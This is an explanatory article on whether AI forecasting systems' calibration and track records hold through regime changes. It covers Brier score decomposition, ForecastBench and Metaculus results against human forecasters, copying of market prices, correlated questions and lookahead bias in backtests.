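# Do AI Forecasters' Track Records Hold When Political, Economic or Technological Conditions Change?

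## What are a track record, calibration and a regime change?

Probabilistic forecasting means assigning a probability to an event before the outcome is known, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 70% chance that a bill passes by June. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools, that makes such forecasts about politics, economics, technology and other fields. Its track record is the score of its past forecasts against what happened. These records have become good. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically clear gap between several AI systems and a panel of elite human forecasters.

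A forecaster has been well calibrated if events it gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time, events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and so on. Anyone who relies on its next forecasts needs that calibration to last, including through a change of government, a financial crisis or the arrival of a new technology. Its track record covers only the conditions under which it was collected, and whether the calibration carries over to other conditions is unsettled. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration under distribution shift (trustworthy probabilities after the process behind the outcomes has changed) among the things that future work still has to provide.

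### How an AI forecaster arrives at a probability

A forecaster's track record starts with questions that have unambiguous answers. One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The answer will come from a source named in the question, the Office for National Statistics release of August 13. Without a named source, two people could score the same forecast differently.

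A language model can answer from memory, but its memory stops at some date, so most systems search for news. In the AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*), the model writes a query, reads the results and uses them to choose its next query. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) takes at most ten steps. At each step, the model outputs an action, such as a web search or a request for a data series, and an updated summary containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The update imitates Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, but the language model produces the new number without calculating it from the formula. When the model submits a forecast, the software raises anything below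 2% to 2% and lowers anything above 98% to 98%.

Two runs of the same system on the same question can produce very different forecasts. Murphy traces five runs that all started at 50% and diverged as their searches found different evidence. Developers therefore run the system several times and combine the answers, usually by averaging. Murphy uses five runs, and Alur and colleagues use ten. The AIA Forecaster also has a "supervisor", another model that compares the reasoning of the ten runs and searches for facts that would settle their disagreements, such as the correct base rate (how often events of that kind happen). The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average only when its confidence in the revision is high.

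The last step is recalibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities to correct a known pattern of error. Language models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues describe forecasts of around 60% for events whose true probability is more like 85%, and they suspect that training on human ratings causes this. They correct it with a form of Platt scaling, which converts the probability to odds, raises the odds to the power √3 (about 1.73), and converts back. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 80% becomes 92%. They took the exponent from earlier work on combining forecasts to avoid tuning it to their own test questions.

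### Scoring ten forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the standard illustration: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, the long-run proportion that occurs should be 30%. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

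The Brier score reflects both. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. The score is also "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Here are ten invented forecasts.

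| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 3 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 5 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| 6 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 7 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 8 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 9 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 10 | 80% | No | 0.64 |

The errors add up to 2.20, so the Brier score is 0.22. The score doesn't show that the forecaster did well at 20%, where one event in five happened, and badly at 80%, where only three in five did.

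The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973 how to take the score apart. Group the forecasts by stated probability. For each group, call the stated probability p, the share of its events that happened q, and the group's share of all forecasts w. Call the overall share of events that happened b. Then, summing over the groups,

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the full derivation. Within a group, a share q of the events has an error of (1 − p)² and the rest have an error of p², so the average error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging the q(1 − q) terms over the groups gives b(1 − b) − Σ w(q − b)², and the formula follows.

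The sum Σ w(p − q)² measures miscalibration. In the table only the 80% group contributes, half of 0.2², or 0.02. The sum Σ w(q − b)² measures discrimination. Four of the ten events happened, so b is 0.4, and the two groups came in at 0.2 and 0.6, each 0.2 away; that gives 0.04, which the formula subtracts because discrimination improves a score. What remains, b(1 − b) = 0.24, is the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves, and no forecaster can do anything about it. The total is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, as before. A forecaster who had said 40% ten times would have scored 0.24, with perfect calibration and no discrimination, a case that Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, use to make the same point. (Their own subject is the equivalent score for numerical forecasts.)

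The opposite case matters more for AI forecasters. Wang and colleagues warn that a system can earn a good Brier score by distinguishing well between events that happen and those that don't, yet still be overconfident, and anyone weighing a probability against possible losses needs the probability itself to be right. They therefore also report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of forecasts, weighted by group size. It is 0.10 for the forecasts in the table.

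Recalibration changes only the miscalibration term. Moving every 80% forecast to another number leaves the groups the same, so discrimination doesn't change. If this forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, the Brier score would have fallen to 0.20. But the correction has to match the error. The √3 adjustment, designed for forecasters whose forecasts are too close to 50%, would turn these forecasts into 8% and 92% and raise the score to 0.257, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

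On the real questions that Alur and colleagues used, the adjustment improved the score for the average of ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervisor's extra searching produced. When they instead fitted the correction to an older, separate set of questions, the score was 0.1104, which kept a little over half of that gain. Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro. How well a correction based on past errors works therefore depends on whether future errors are similar.

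Ten forecasts are weak evidence of calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% five times will see three or fewer of those events happen about a quarter of the time. Even with more data, a forecaster can be calibrated over a whole record and miscalibrated on an identifiable part of it. In Dawid's example, put in terms of rain, a forecaster treats every day as independent and gives the frequency of rain so far as the chance of rain. Over the years these forecasts come out calibrated, but if wet days tend to follow wet days, they are too low after every wet day.

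### When the process itself changes

Dawid proved that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian forecaster ends up calibrated if the processes the forecaster considers possible include the one that generates the outcomes. The guarantee no longer holds when the outcomes start coming from a process outside that set.

A regime is a period in which the process that produces outcomes stays roughly the same, and a regime change is a lasting change in that process. A rare event can happen without a regime change, as an Oxford Martin School article co-written by the econometrician David Hendry shows with dice. A fair die lands on six ten times in a row about once in 60 million attempts, and the chance of a six on the next roll is still one in six. But if a cheat switches on a hidden magnet that favours sixes, the chance of a six changes, and every calculation that assumes a fair die is wrong until somebody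 notices.

A fluke and a regime change can look identical at first, but later outcomes distinguish them. Hendry and Mizon calculate in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* that in a stable process, two successive independent outcomes, each ten standard deviations from the average, have a probability below one in 10,000. If the average has shifted, though, later outcomes gather around the new average, and results that would have been extremely unlikely become ordinary. A forecaster's next predictions are due before this evidence arrives.

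Communist parties held power across Eastern Europe for about four decades. A forecaster who gave each of them a 98% chance of keeping power for another year would have built an excellent record until 1989 and 1990, when one after another lost power. In economics, Hendry was teaching at the Bank of Japan in March 2009 when news came that Japanese exports had fallen 40% in a year. His audience expected a return to the average, but the fall reached 70%. Technology changes conditions more slowly and can move the average further. Hendry and Mizon note that real income per head grew by a fraction of one percent a year until the Industrial Revolution and now grows by around 2% a year in the rich countries of the OECD.

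A change can be "lasting" without being permanent. Japanese exports recovered, and Hamilton (2014), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, counts recessions, financial panics and currency crises as changes of regime although economies come out of them. In the models described in *Regime-Switching Models*, each regime has some probability of continuing into the next period. A probability of 1 makes the change permanent, while 0.9 gives a regime that lasts ten periods on average. The line between a rare event and a short regime is therefore partly a matter of judgment. Hendry and Mizon cite a count of 84 falls of more than 10% in consumption per head, mainly caused by wars, in 21 countries over about 150 years. They treat these disasters as rare draws from a fixed distribution, but note that they became much less frequent after the Second World War, which looks like a change in the process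 that produces them.

### Live tests, backtests and the human yardstick

There are two ways to build a track record. In a live test, the forecaster answers questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In a backtest, it answers questions about past events as if from an earlier date, with its search tools limited to material that had appeared by then. A live test cannot leak the answers, but it can't be scored until they are known. Wang and colleagues add that scores from different periods are hard to compare because the questions differ. A backtest can be scored the same day because the answers are already known.

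A backtest also needs a model that has not already learned what happened. A model's training data is supposed to contain nothing from after its training cutoff, which OpenAI gives as May 31, 2024 for o3. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) caution in *ForecastBench* that such dates are estimates and that later stages of training can add newer facts, one of several ways in which information about the future leaks into backtests. Even with a clean cutoff, the test can use only events from the narrow window between the cutoff and the present. Alur and colleagues drew their 1,610 hardest questions from markets that resolved during seven weeks in spring 2025, and Murphy drew his from two dates two weeks apart that autumn. Scores from such windows can describe one set of conditions in detail, but they provide little information about any other.

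ForecastBench is a live test from the Forecasting Research Institute, which releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from templates applied to databases, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Database questions have horizons (the time between forecast and outcome) of seven days to ten years. While a market question is open, the institute scores forecasts against the crowd's current estimate, so part of a system's score measures agreement with other forecasters rather than with events. According to Epoch AI, the ForecastBench leaderboard converts results into a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index. The basic formula is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 for answering 50% every time and 53 for the ten forecasts in the table.

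ForecastBench uses a panel of superforecasters as its human benchmark. The term comes from a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and their colleagues put the most accurate 2% of first-year participants in elite teams. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and planned a new round for autumn 2026. It uses a statistical adjustment to extrapolate from the 2024 answers to today's questions, and says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

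Metaculus, a forecasting platform with a large human community, also runs live tests. It asks the major models most of its open questions using a fixed prompt, holds tournaments for outside developers' bots, and pays a hand-picked group of professional forecasters to answer around 100 questions per tournament for comparison. Its model leaderboard counts only forecasts a model makes within a year of its first, because accuracy tends to worsen as the training data ages.

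## How good are AI forecasters' records, and how much do they prove?

In autumn 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) extrapolated the trend in AI scores linearly and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. AI matched them a little before November 2026.

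### Results on ForecastBench and Metaculus

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the leading AI systems differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the differences from the superforecasters aren't statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the systems are equally accurate, since a small but real human lead would often produce a p-value of 0.14 too. The institute notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the ranking may shift as more questions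 resolve. It interprets the results as parity and doesn't claim an AI lead.

AI systems caught up with the superforecasters in May 2026 on questions drawn from databases, which the institute calls dataset questions. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard includes a new system once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it enters. The institute considers market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill because they often depend on one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up numbers and working out base rates. In July, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry became the first AI systems to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

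Metaculus compares bots with its professional forecasters ("Pros") on questions that both answer in the same few days. Each season it forms a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their scores on questions the Pros don't answer, and combines their forecasts. It combines the Pros' forecasts too. To score the bot team against the Pros on a yes/no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave to it. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio, so it is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the Pros gave 61% to what happened and the bots gave 50%, the bots score −20.

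| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 95% interval −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

The bots showed no clear improvement for a year, then almost closed the gap with the Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the small gain between spring and summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The best individual forecasters are still mostly human. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

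The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, on about the same number of questions, so the two teams' forecasts must have come closer on individual questions as well as on average. According to Metaculus, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots nearly made up for it by winning many of the others by larger margins.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament where people and machines compete individually. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a season of about fifty questions in which humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In the summer season, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, as of August 20. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, calls such placings exhibition results in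 *Tetlock Among the Machines* and doesn't treat them as a strict test. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considered it settled that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He thought the remaining task was to learn how that success decays on other kinds of question.

### A human baseline from July 2024

The superforecasters on ForecastBench gave all their answers on July 21, 2024, so the institute has to adjust for question difficulty to compare them with systems answering today's questions. It measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market's own price. For dataset questions, it fits a statistical model with one term for each forecaster and one for each question, using forecasters who answered in several rounds to link the rounds. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and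 colleagues had to compare them entirely through AI models that linked their rounds. Comparing newer systems with the superforecasters requires a longer series of these links.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's published data from August 2026, shows that half the weight of the superforecasters' overall score falls on a small number of questions. The score weights market and dataset questions equally, but only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, so those 57 counted for as much as 521 dataset questions.

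Good Judgment objected to the parity claim within weeks. The company sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* points out that members of the 2024 panel worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and the original Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals. The company also objects to the questions. Two of the institute's own examples of market questions are whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can largely answer these from a sports database or a climate record. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which data are sparse.

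The objection to the baseline fairly describes what "parity with superforecasters" means on ForecastBench, but it doesn't show that a fresh team would beat the AI forecasters, and the Metaculus results suggest that it might not. On Metaculus, the Pros answer the same questions as the bots at the same time and discuss one another's forecasts, yet their lead has nearly gone. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus in July for the fact that Pros had led every season "by a large margin", which was true of the seasons published by then. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the narrower gap in the spring season on September 2.

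Superforecasters had doubts about ForecastBench before AI reached its baseline. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass that baseline by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects the reservations they gave with their answers. One respondent observed that with new AI entries every two weeks, one would eventually pass the baseline by luck.

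As of early December, the institute does not appear to have published results from its new superforecaster round, and Alexander's November post still relied on the July figures.

### Copying the market

GPT-4.5 led the language models on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer ones, largely by repeating the market price in its prompt. The benchmark's tournament prompts include that price, taken about ten days before forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Bastani and colleagues found that the model returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and that its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

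Dominus tested whether any system on ForecastBench does better than the market price. ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from each forecaster's, so an adjusted score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the market. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were worse than the market and none was better, after a correction for running so many tests at once.

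Before the correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which left 90 that might have been equal to it. Even if none of the 90 had an edge, about two would look better than the market by chance, because a 95% interval falls wholly on the favourable side 2.5% of the time. Two did look better, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, so the correction matters. But other people had singled out both before this analysis, so Dominus argues that their uncorrected p-values (0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters) deserve some weight. That seems right, and it makes Cassi's result the best evidence so far that an AI system can add information to a market price.

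The test is harsher than it sounds because it compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which is more accurate than the older price in the prompt (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Copying the older price would earn about 70.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters 75.6. But three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.9 or lower, so they would have done at least as well by copying the price they were given.

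The institute also runs its own plain models, without search tools, on the same questions with and without the market price. They score a median of 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. So most of those models' performance on market questions comes from the traders. How much other developers' systems rely on the price is less clear. Some anonymous entries land within half a point of it on more than half of their forecasts, but a good forecaster looking at a good market will often agree with it, and the data don't show whether these entries agreed with the price or copied it.

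Removing the market price from the prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because a system with a search tool can look it up. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this piggybacking on human forecasts. They propose giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much it improves on that forecast.

In summer 2026 the Financial Times ran a similar test, comparing an AI system, the markets and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. It replayed the decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls meant to keep later information out. Good Judgment reports that the AI only matched the market. According to its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it had started from Polymarket, a prediction market,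 and a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet recognise where the market was wrong.

Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by putting a rate cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90%. This is weak evidence of greater skill, because forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064 if the cut happens and makes it about 0.15 worse if it doesn't. The whole backtest also contains only about fourteen rate decisions, since the Fed schedules eight a year.

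If an AI forecaster's calibration comes from copying market prices, it will hold through a change in conditions only as well as the market's does. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures markets swung towards the view that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The company chose this example itself, and no AI was being tested, but a system anchored to the market would have swung too. A record built on copying market prices is also no guide to how a system will do on questions for which no market exists.

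### Ten weeks of questions

ForecastBench contains questions with horizons of up to ten years, but it has existed only since 2024. In April 2026, Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions had resolved and that these leaned towards the shortest horizons. Individual systems have much shorter records. The Cassi entry that ranked above the superforecasters on market questions is labelled 2026-05-10, the date of a ForecastBench round. If that was its first round, its record in mid-July was less than ten weeks long. Metaculus asked its spring questions between January and mid-April and scored them on events up to May.

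A tournament that lasts a few months can include surprises, but it seldom includes both a lasting change and questions asked after it. Forecasters who expect little to happen do well in most seasons. On Metaculus, 67% of the yes/no questions in the spring tournament resolved No, close to the platform's usual 70%. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice helps in an ordinary season, but a system that follows it to excess can have the same record as one that would notice when the status quo has ended.

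Choosing an AI forecaster by its Brier score, where lower is better, can mean passing over one that foresees rare events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these base rates scores 0.149. One who also predicts every rare event perfectly scores about 0.125. A third, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the other questions, cutting the error on them from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and ranks first.

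Metaculus's logarithmic score penalizes a missed surprise more heavily. Suppose the Pros give an event 20%, the bots give it 2%, and it happens. The bots lose 230 points on that question. This one miss lowers their average over the 99 questions of the spring comparison by 2.3 points, nearly twice the gap between the two teams. Two teams that nearly tie over 99 questions could therefore still forecast the next real surprise quite differently.

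### Records that belong to a predecessor

The two Metaculus scores, −20 and −1.25, are less than a year apart but come from different AI systems. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey of bot makers, the ten best-placed outside respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Neither model was available in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus also let developers change their bots during the season, so even one season's score can combine results from several versions of a bot.

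Most of these replacements improved accuracy, but improvement isn't guaranteed and may not extend to every subject. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no search tools. On the later half of the questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for always stating the base rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no better than Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009, a small but statistically clear difference. The newer models' later training cutoffs should have helped them, because they could have learned some of the answers during training.

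Changes within a single category can be larger than changes in the averages. On 34 questions about geopolitics, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, the best of any model, and its successor scored 0.229, the worst. With so few questions, much of that gap may be luck. Still, someone who chose Opus 4.1 for its geopolitical record and then upgraded would have had no warning of the decline.

A model without search differs a good deal from a full forecasting system. Developers can backtest a new version on old questions before they switch to it, but its training data may already include the outcomes.

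### How many forecasts is a record worth?

Live scores are persuasive because they include so many forecasts. Dominus's analysis covers 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. But most of these are different systems' answers to the same few thousand questions, and many of the questions depend on one another. For example, an increase in protests in one country is related to an increase in its neighbour, and a rise in a share price by Friday is related to a rise in a stock index.

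Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Take a group of m questions, each with probability p of a Yes, and let ρ be the correlation between any two outcomes. The variance of the number of Yes answers is

m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the questions are independent, ρ is zero and the bracket equals 1. Otherwise the bracket is the factor by which the variance increases, and dividing the number of forecasts by it gives the effective sample size.

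Suppose a forecaster gives each of 500 events a 20% chance. The events fall into ten groups of 50, such as ten elections or ten regional crises, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2. The 500 forecasts are then equivalent to about 500 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 46 independent ones. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 46), or 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if all 500 were independent.

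If 28% of the events happened, the forecaster missed by eight points. If the events were independent, that miss would be more than four standard errors, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. With the correlation, it is 1.4 standard errors, which happens by chance quite often. The correlation also makes a good record weaker evidence, which matters more to someone about to rely on one. If exactly 20% of the events happened, the data are still compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 8% to 32%.

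Asking more questions about the same ten situations hardly helps. With 100 questions in each group, the effective sample size rises from 46 to 48, and it can never exceed 50, the number of groups divided by ρ. Spreading the original 500 questions over twenty groups of 25 raises it to 86. The correlation of 0.2 is illustrative, and real groups will differ. To account for this problem, Metaculus gives some related questions less weight on its bot-only list, but it counts every question fully in the comparison with the Pros. On ForecastBench, about half of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulate come from a single database of armed conflict and protest.

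Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's human forecasters with the prediction market on 16 races in the November 2026 US midterms, as of the day before the vote. Superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters had given the Democrats better chances than the market in Iowa (52% against 43%), Ohio (85% against 74%) and Michigan (84% against 75%), and Democrats won all three. Polymarket was closer in Maine and Nebraska. Democrats did well nationally, so leaning towards them in several states was largely one correct judgement, which the score counts several times. If the correlation between races is 0.2, sixteen races provide as much evidence as four independent ones.

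Different AI systems also tend to make their larger errors on the same questions. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between models' squared errors on the later questions, up from 0.42 on the earlier ones. If the correlation were as high among the 17 entries that passed the superforecasters on dataset questions, averaging all 17 would remove about as much noise as averaging fewer than two independent systems.

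### Winning by betting on one state of the world

Correlated questions also affect which forecaster ranks first. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 that must forecast American politics and economics for 2025, when many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each answer under a Republican and under a Democratic president and averages the two. But a system has a better chance of ranking first if it picks one candidate and forecasts as if that candidate had already won.

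For example, suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning the presidency. Half of the questions have a 90% chance of resolving Yes under a Republican president and a 10% chance under a Democratic one, and the other half have the reverse. The honest forecaster averages over both outcomes and answers 50% on every question, while the gambler assumes a Republican win and answers 90% or 10%.

| Forecaster | Brier score if Republicans win | Brier score if Democrats win | Average |
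|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The honest forecaster scores much better on average but loses to the gambler half the time. If there are two gamblers, each betting on a different candidate, the honest forecaster never comes first. The winning gambler will also look perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the events it put at 90% will have happened. But that calibration depends on the election result, since only 10% of those events would have happened if the other candidate had won.

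The winner of one forecasting contest for 2022 admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether language models do the same, because the models' answers are often too inconsistent to amount to a single bet. Even without any such intention, if several hundred systems lean in different directions, those whose leanings match the year's events will rise on the leaderboard, and their scores will overstate how good they are.

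Metaculus picks the ten bots for its team on one set of questions and scores them against the Pros on another, so a bot's luck on individual questions in the first set doesn't help it in the comparison. But both sets come from the same four months, so a bot that happened to assume the right course of events for that period would do well on both.

Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that any one election or pandemic is an open question in only one of them. A forecaster that gambles on such events is unlikely to guess right in every period. A live test would need years to cover enough periods, and few systems stay in service that long. A backtest can cover them in an afternoon, as long as the model has no access to the outcomes.

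## How does the future leak into tests on past questions?

The main live tests of AI forecasters began in 2024, so no live record includes the 2008 financial crisis or the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Only a backtest could show how a current system would have forecast either of them. Economists routinely backtest their own models. They estimate a model on data up to some date, forecast the next period, move the date forward and repeat, so one test can cover several recessions.

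Economists can test a statistical model on past questions because they can easily re-estimate it on data that stop at any date. But developers train a large language model once, on text that runs up to its cutoff, so for any earlier date the training text already includes accounts of what happened next. Researchers have trained series of models on text that stops at successive years, but according to *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), these models are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern commercial ones.

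Testing only on events after the cutoff avoids this problem, but those events cover less and less time. Paleka and colleagues found that developers were moving cutoffs closer to release dates and replacing models sooner, and warn that backtesting may become impossible if developers update models continuously. A backtest that covers several regimes must therefore rely mostly on events from before the cutoff, where the model may know the answers. Tests on events after the cutoff can also leak, because both the questions and the search results can contain information from the future.

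### Memorised outcomes

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020, and asked whether the share price went up or down, allowing the answer "unknown". The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A backtest that shows this model the Kodak headline and asks for a forecast may therefore be measuring its memory. Finance researchers call this problem lookahead bias, which means that a forecast uses information from after its own date.

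Gao and colleagues measure recall by adding the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down". For company news from 2020, the total averaged about 0.88. For 2024, after the model's December 2023 cutoff, it stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries. In a parallel test on companies' capital spending, the model's recall was far weaker, but it was again highest for 2020, with another peak in 2008. News coverage was exceptionally heavy in both years. The periods testers would most want to replay are therefore among those the model has memorised best.

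This memory seems to affect the forecasts. The model rated 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. Each step up that scale was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher, and the effect was about a third larger where recall was one standard deviation higher. The extra effect disappeared for headlines from 2024, but that is weak evidence because recall hardly varies after the cutoff, which makes any such effect hard to detect. Recall may also be higher on dramatic days, when headlines move prices more anyway. But Gao and colleagues also found that the direction the model recalled predicted returns even with no headline in the prompt, and neither objection applies to that result.

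The effect may still be small for everyday stock forecasts. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by He and colleagues, who trained models only on text up to given dates and used them to predict next-day returns from news. Trading on these predictions earned about the same risk-adjusted return as trading on those of a much larger, conventionally trained model. If memorization had helped the larger model a great deal, it should have done clearly better. But a model is more likely to have memorized an election result or the outbreak of a war than a typical share's move on a typical day, so this finding may not apply to forecasts of major events.

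### Blurred economic history

A model may remember some economic statistics more accurately than others. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without search, for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. From 1990 to 2019, its typical error was about 0.1 percentage points for unemployment and no more than 0.3 for inflation. For GDP growth, the error was over one point, and the model followed the booms and recessions but missed many of the swings from quarter to quarter.

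GDP is harder partly because statistical agencies revise it. The first official estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed the US economy shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8%, and later revisions put the decline at more than 8%. A forecaster in February 2009 had only the first figure. When Crane and colleagues asked the model for first-published growth figures, its answers resembled a weighted average of about two-thirds the first figure and one-third the revised one. A model tested as if it were early 2009 would therefore have some information about how severe the recession turned out to be. Databases can also replace original figures with revised ones. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron. After it restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, many databases no longer reported the original numbers.

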